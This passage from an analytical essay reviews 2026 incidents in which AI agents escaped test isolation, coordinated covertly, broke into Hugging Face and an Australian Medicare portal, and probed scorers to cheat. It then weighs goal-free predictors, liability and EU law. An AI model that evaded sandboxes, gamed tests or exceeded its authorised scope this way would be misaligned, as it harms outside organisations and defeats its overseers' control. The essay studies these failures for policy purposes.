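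The public posting did little harm, and its method was good enough that other participants adopted it. The posting also came from two conflicting instructions, so it is a poor example of a model inventing its own goal. The model's persistence is more worrying. OpenAI points out that each step in a long job can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused, so a scaffold that checks actions one at a time may approve the whole sequence.

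OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions improved their behaviour for longer. At least some of the unwanted actions therefore happened because a model had lost track of an instruction. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

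### The Hugging Face incident

A larger failure had already happened by the time OpenAI published that account. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to find and exploit a software weakness. The agents were meant to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, along with passwords and similar credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

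Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

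METR concludes that the intrusion was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The transcripts show that within hours of making contact, the agents had a way to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Early coverage had presented the intrusion as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

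Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Others declined, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Some risked their own task to run experiments that might help the other agents, which is hard to explain by a reward for each agent's own result.

OpenAI found that attempts to probe and get around the test environment became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during a training run. OpenAI believes the agents began doing this by generalising from training in which they were supposed to cooperate.

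The tasks contributed too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible as specified. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside the set. We would expect this from the inequality above, because a model that keeps trying an impossible task can succeed only by dishonest means.

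OpenAI had run these agents without many of the protections in its products. In a test it built afterwards, running the models in the production ChatGPT scaffold with its usual instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, without any change to the weights. Some risk remains at the scale on which developers work. If a model would break out in one run in 50 without the scaffold, a hundredfold reduction makes that one in 5,000, and the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

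### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the incident, OpenAI temporarily stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also expanded its use of rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The problem continued, and in September OpenAI announced that it would pause nearly all remaining training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

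On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was the same weakness as in July, but this time OpenAI found it before release. OpenAI still launched two GPT-6.2 models in November.

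### Training, imitation and faulty tests

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, Bengio attributes the incidents mainly to how developers train the models. In his account, a model picks up goals from the human text it imitates, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for right answers, completed tasks and human raters' approval. After training ends, Bengio writes, the system behaves as if rewards were still coming, so the best way to predict a more capable agent is to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do. It would have instrumental goals, including staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings. He uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for observable behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness.

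Bengio's account also covers the agents that took risks for others. According to the summary in the Italian article *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), developers may already reward groups of agents for shared results, so an agent could benefit from giving up an individual reward. He notes that the details of such training are not public, and he presents his whole account as a set of hypotheses.

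The best evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning is that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during training runs, and that OpenAI's earlier models gave up where the long-running model kept trying. The evidence for long-term aims such as self-preservation is weaker. Developers reward the results of single tasks, which would most naturally teach a model to do whatever scores well on the current task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also focused mostly on how a test would score them.

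Imitation could produce some of the same behaviour without any reward. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They argue that imitating people plausibly starts it and later training amplifies it. Human writing includes many stories about hackers, conspiracies and machines that escape. But imitation alone doesn't explain why the behaviour became more common during reinforcement learning, after pretraining had ended. Pretraining may have supplied the ideas, and rewards may have made the model more likely to act on them.

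Other critics focus on the people who set up the tests. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to Bengio's early comments on the incident, according to The Indian Express's *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*. She argued that software has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives and tests its developers chose, so deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence about the developer's precautions. She also warned that treating the model as the wrongdoer makes a business decision look like an unavoidable technical fact.

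The impossible tasks and the missing protections both support Dignum's explanation. So does OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May and that the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. Her explanation is compatible with Bengio's, since the developer also chooses the rewards, but the two suggest different remedies. Better isolation and working tests might have prevented the break-in but still left a model inclined to cheat when a customer gives it an impossible job. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments never joined the unauthorised exchange, so that inclination alone did not determine what happened.

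### The same goal in a customer's code

A company that sold a goal-free predictor would avoid training in such an inclination through rewards, but it would not protect its customers from badly specified goals. Suppose the printing firm's program picks the action most likely to make a statement true, and the owner has written the statement as "the ledger shows this invoice as paid". If the program may edit the ledger, marking the invoice as paid makes the statement true with a probability near 1, compared with 0.71 for sending a corrected invoice, so the program marks it as paid. This is reward hacking without reinforcement learning, because the line of code that selects the highest-scoring action does the optimising.

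The owner can fix this more easily than a customer can fix a trained agent, because the goal is in her own code. She can rewrite the goal to require 1,200 euros in the bank account, or remove the permission to edit the ledger, and nothing of the old goal remains to affect the firm's other programs. To limit persistence, she can add a line that stops the program, for example after 20 steps or when no action has more than a 5% chance of success. With a trained agent, she can change the instructions, but the tendency learned in training stays in the weights. The Anthropic study suggests that it can appear in jobs unlike those in which it was learned.

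However, a customer could write a harmful goal into the code, such as stealing from the bookkeeper, and a program that ranks actions by their chance of success would never refuse. Some of OpenAI's agents did refuse, even when their group was going ahead. That restraint also came from training, and a company selling a bare predictor would have to replace it with a guardrail or trust each customer to write limits.

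The predictor may also have an agent's habits if its developer trained it on human text or agents' records. If the firm's program uses a base model to predict a debt collector's next action, the model may suggest threats because some debt collectors make them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested something similar by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to imitate tool-use records built to resemble those of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The records contained actions and results but no reasoning, and the model received no rewards. Afterwards it leaked information and attempted blackmail more often, although blackmail remained below 3%. A seller's promise that it had never trained its model with rewards would not have ruled out this behavior.

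Some buyers might instead take a model trained to act and use it without its scaffold. That removes the tools, the passwords and the loop that feeds results back, but the effects of the training can return when somebody connects the model to a new loop. The developer's scaffold may also have been restraining the model, as OpenAI's hundredfold reduction indicates. A customer who rents such a model through the API and writes a simple loop around it, as the printing firm's programmer did, gets the trained-in persistence and has to rebuild the restraints.

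## Who buys predictors, and who answers for the agent

A company that sold goal-free predictors would need customers who prefer them to finished agents. Some might want only answers. Others might want an agent but care how often it has accidents, because they expect to pay for them. No company sells a general goal-free predictor, so current sales are little evidence about either group, but they show what such a company would be competing with.

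### What customers buy now

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after filing its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. An amended version reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $16.96 billion for the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revenue for the same months of 2025 was $2.5 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Part-year figures like these are normally unaudited. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work.

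It is harder to tell how much of this money pays for Anthropic's own agents and how much for plain access to its models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a confidential draft, divides 2025 revenue into about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use and $789 million (17%) from subscriptions. But programmers can use Claude Code by subscription or pay per token, and companies that wrote their own scaffolds also pay per token. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who bought access to Claude through those companies' cloud services. Many of these customers probably run their own programs, though some use their cloud accounts for Claude Code.

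The figures for Claude Code are unaudited run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. In December 2025 Anthropic put the product's run rate above $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. A PitchBook investor note (2026) gives $2.5 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported in November 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came from selling API access to businesses, so plain API access was probably a larger business than Claude Code then. These figures don't show whether it still is, because total revenue has since grown several times over.

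More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Office workers who don't write code spend much less, averaging under $75 a month on Claude's enterprise plan (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same age, according to the prospectus passage Rijo quotes. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, so people who open the application to ask a question will find an agent in the same window.

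Plain access is still a large business, which suggests that many customers want to write their own scaffolds. This is mildly encouraging for a seller of predictors. But these customers are buying Claude, which Anthropic trained to act, so their purchases are no evidence that they would accept a model without that training.

### RAND's two worlds

Gwern argued that businesses that let programs act will beat those that only take advice. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much a whole economy might lose by limiting itself to advice. He compared a Tool World, where narrow, specialised AI systems make people more productive, with an Agent World, where AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves, so more computing power means more workers.

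Sytsma put both worlds into a model of economic growth and simulated the years 2025 to 2045 many times, with randomly varied inputs. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and its economy ended about 3.6 times larger. A steady lead of 3.8 points over 20 years would make its economy only about 2.1 times as large, and a lead of 2.6 points about 1.7 times. A minority of simulations with explosive growth probably raised the figure to 3.6, since Agent World finished several orders of magnitude ahead in some simulations.

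The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much the economy invests in computing. When agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the lead in growth reached 25 points or more by 2045, but partial adoption brought much smaller gains.

The scenarios, which Sytsma calls stylized, mark the two ends of a range and are not predictions. Agent World also assumes that developers have solved AI safety and alignment, and that the transition has no major costs. On those assumptions, Tool World would be the better choice only if its safety, stability or fairer distribution were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. The model cannot show whether they are worth that much, because it assumes there are no accidents.

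If companies sold only predictors, neither scenario would apply. Customers would still build agents, so the economy would keep some of the gains from autonomous work. How much it kept would depend on how much worse those agents were. The RAND figures are a poor estimate of this proposal's cost because they are for an economy with no autonomous agents at all.

### A choice over one task

For a single customer, the comparison is simpler. Suppose a completed task is worth $100. An agent built around a predictor succeeds 40% of the time and costs $5 to run, while an agent whose model was trained to act succeeds 80% of the time and costs $10. Either one may also cause an accident that does $50,000 of damage, with a chance of 0.01% for the wrapped predictor and 0.1% for the trained agent. The average value of a task to the buyer is

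s × v − c − b × q × L

where s is the chance of success, v the value of a completed task, c the running cost, q the chance of an accident, L the damage and b the share of the damage that the buyer pays for.

| | Wrapped predictor | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the work | $40 | $80 |
| Running cost | $5 | $10 |
| Net before accidents | $35 | $70 |
| Expected cost of accidents | $5 | $50 |
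| Net if the buyer pays for accidents (b = 1) | $30 | $20 |
| Net if somebody else pays (b = 0) | $35 | $70 |

A buyer does better with the predictor only when b, the share of accident damage the buyer pays for, is above about 78%. A buyer who pays for three-quarters of the damage still does better with the trained agent.

The ranking is the same whether the buyer or the seller pays for the damage, provided that one of them does. If sellers paid and added the expected damage to their prices, the trained agent would cost $60 per task and the wrapped predictor $10, again leaving the buyer with $20 and $30. The trained agent ranks higher only when the damage falls on outsiders, such as a company whose computers an agent breaks into.

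All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured accident rates for the two kinds of agent on the same work. A small customer couldn't measure them either. If the printing firm handed over a dozen late invoices a month, it would expect an accident about once every seven years with the trained agent and once every 70 years with the predictor. To be 95% confident that an agent's accident rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without an accident. The firm will notice within weeks that the trained agent finishes twice as many jobs, but it may never learn that the agent's accident rate is ten times as high.

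### Buyers who want only answers

Accidents matter less to customers who never intended to let a program act. Several industries have bought or funded narrow predictors of this kind for years.

Credit scores are the clearest case. FICO, an American company, sells lenders a number that summarises how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments, and each lender decides whom to lend to and at what rate. FICO earned about $920 million from scores in its 2024 financial year. This is close to a small-scale version of the commercial proposal, since one company supplies the prediction and its customers write the rules for using it.

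Weather forecasters use predictors too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund, has run a machine-learning forecast alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Developers train such a model to match records of past weather, and a forecast of rain can't make it rain, so predictions that affect their own truth are hardly a problem.

Auditors have a professional reason to want only answers, since they have to judge a client's books without changing them. In 2023 the accounting firm KPMG formed an alliance with MindBridge, whose software scores ledger entries for the risk of error or fraud. Scientists use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In January 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay a total of $82.5 million upfront to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that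 builds on AlphaFold, but this was for joint work on new drugs, and the predictions were only one part of that work.

The Canadian and German governments have funded LawZero's research to develop a more general predictor, but the system doesn't exist yet, and neither government has agreed to buy its answers.

Most of these predictors answer one recurring kind of question, so buyers can check thousands of old predictions against what happened. A general predictor would also have to answer questions that nobody has asked before, for which no such record exists. People also often want answers based on information that somebody first has to find. An AI company can sell them an agent that searches for this information, but the agent may also take other actions.

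### Duties under the EU AI Act

The responsibility premise is that whoever builds the scaffold sets the goal and answers for the actions. The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal rule on this. It assigns separate duties to the company that provides a model, the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer").

Under the Act, a model alone isn't a system, but becomes part of one when somebody adds components such as a user interface. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

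A provider's duties depend mostly on what the system is for. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, build it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and show that it meets the requirements before anyone uses it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs, and assign competent people to oversee the system. These high-risk duties do not apply yet.

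The same job can put the printing firm in different positions:

| How the firm gets its agent | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribes to ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | OpenAI | The firm |
| Writes a scaffold around a model trained to act | The model's developer | The firm | The firm |
| Writes a scaffold around a goal-free predictor | The predictor's developer | The firm | The firm |
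| Retrains an open model on a very large scale | Probably the firm | The firm | The firm |

The firm counts as a provider in the second and third rows even if it never sells its agent, because the Act covers systems that an organisation builds for its own use. Reminding other companies about invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the firm's duties would be light, mainly making sure the bookkeeper knows she is writing to an AI, unless this is obvious. If the firm extended its agent to judge whether private individuals are creditworthy, it would take on the full duties of a high-risk provider. A subscriber that used a general-purpose agent for the same purpose could become a provider too.

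The last row applies to companies like Cursor. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. By its vice president's estimate, Cursor passed that threshold with Composer 2. Hosted scaffolds such as Claude Managed Agents are harder to classify because the customer writes the instructions while Anthropic runs the loop.

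The Act therefore supports part of the responsibility premise, because a customer who builds an agent takes on the duties that apply to AI systems. But the model's developer keeps duties of its own, and the Act doesn't distinguish between the second row and the third. Something that outputs predictions can count as an AI system, and a model counts as general-purpose because of the range of tasks it can do, whether or not anyone trained it to pursue goals. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. A predictor's developer could try to rebut this presumption by arguing that a model without goals poses less risk, and this seems to be the main way the lack of goals could reduce the developer's duties.

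Customers also have little right to know what a developer rewarded in training. The developer's technical documentation must cover what the model was designed to optimise for, but that part is for regulators, who can ask to see it. Customers who build on the model receive information about its intended tasks, limits and training data. They could meet every duty of a system provider without learning that the model had been rewarded for getting past obstacles.

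### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act sets out what companies must do but contains little about who compensates whom. A revised EU directive on defective products partly covers compensation. It explicitly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product or a defective component, which could include a model. However, a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains it. If an agent built around a predictor injured someone, the predictor's seller could therefore blame the loop the customer wrote. The directive doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses, which depend on contracts and national law.

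Under European data protection law, a seller of predictions can't always pass responsibility on to its customers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and lenders use the scores. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision about the person if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number. The ruling concerns decisions that significantly affect individuals, so it would not cover a letter about a company's invoice. But a program that always executes the highest-scoring action draws on the predictor as strongly as any lender could. If customers used such programs to make decisions about people, the seller might be treated as making automated decisions itself, as SCHUFA was.

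### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got the portal's server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had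 reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed the public tip address of the agency that runs the portal. Agency staff first saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

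OpenAI trained the model, ran the agent and set the task, so it was responsible whether the fault lay in the weights, the scaffold or the instructions. The case therefore can't show how to divide responsibility between two companies. It does count against the factual half of the responsibility premise, because the task was harmless and didn't call for a break-in. If a customer had given the same model the same task in a simple loop, the customer would have set the goal, but the developer's training would probably have supplied much of the persistence. The customer would still have been partly responsible, since a scaffold that could only read pages from an approved list would have prevented the break-in.

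A program built around a predictor could have done the same thing if its generator had proposed an attack on the server. The builder would then be much more clearly responsible, because the builder would have written the selection rule, chosen the generator and given the program unrestricted access to the internet.

The aftermath suggests that a small builder would struggle to answer for an agent even if the law required it to. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. The printing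 firm would have only its own scaffold's logs, and might not have anyone with time to read them.

It is also unclear whether anyone committed a crime. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and whoever asked about medical spending presumably intended no such access. The government is considering whether the breach broke existing law and whether to make companies report AI-related security incidents. It also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

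### Rules that would favour predictors

In the $100 example, the predictor wins only if the buyer or the seller pays for most of the damage, including damage to outsiders. The simplest rule with this effect is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agent does even if the company was not careless. Anthropic's prospectus already warns that harm from its models could expose it to product liability, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Moran reports that Anthropic also faces a lawsuit from advocacy groups, who accuse it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

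Liability rules affect the two products differently. Suppose a country adopted the responsibility premise as law and held scaffold builders liable, but let sellers of first-party agents limit their liability by contract, leaving outsiders to bear the remaining losses. A firm that built its own agent around a predictor would net $30 per task, while one that subscribed to a trained agent would net $70, so the law would penalize customers for choosing the safer product. To avoid this, the law would have to hold the seller of a first-party agent liable as the builder of its scaffold.

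When one company trained the model and another built the scaffold, a court could divide liability according to what each controlled. The builder would answer for the goal and the permissions, and the developer for behaviour that training had produced and the instructions had forbidden. This fits the evidence on trained agents better than holding the builder liable for everything. It would also help a company selling predictors, because it could show that it had never rewarded such behaviour. But the two sides would dispute what caused the damage, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Courts would need access to training records, or a presumption against a developer that refused to produce them.

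Liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay. If the printing firm had only $10,000 to lose, an accident would cost it no more than that, however great the damage. The expected cost per task would fall to $10 for the trained agent and $1 for the predictor, so the firm would net $60 with the agent and $34 with the predictor, and would choose the agent. Lawmakers could require insurance for the full damage. An insurer that knew the accident rates would charge at least $50 a task for the agent and $5 for the predictor, so the firm would see in the price a difference in risk that it could not detect from a dozen invoices a month. Insurers would need accident records from many customers, which is another reason to adopt the reporting rules that Australia is considering.

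Regulators could also offer lighter duties to developers who can show that they never trained a model to act. Regulators would have to inspect the model's training data as well as its rewards, since a model can learn to act like an agent from trajectories. A goal-free predictor could still help a criminal plan an attack, so regulators would have reason to keep the requirements on testing and misuse. Governments could start smaller, as customers, for example by buying only systems that answer from approved data for research on public statistics.

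Of the policy options, a ban on trained agents would help predictors most but also cause the largest loss. The RAND model's estimate of that loss is too high, because customers could still build their own agents, but the gains in the model would tempt any country outside the ban to train agents. Governments also could not easily tell from outside whether a company was using such agents internally, as OpenAI was when its agent reached the Medicare portal.

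Apart from the lighter duties and the ban, these rules reward whichever system causes less damage, whether or not anyone trained it to pursue goals. Developers of trained agents would respond by making them safer. In the $100 example, a buyer who pays for accidents prefers the trained agent once its accident rate falls from 0.1% to below 0.08%, a reduction of a fifth. OpenAI's tests of its production scaffold suggest that much larger reductions are possible.
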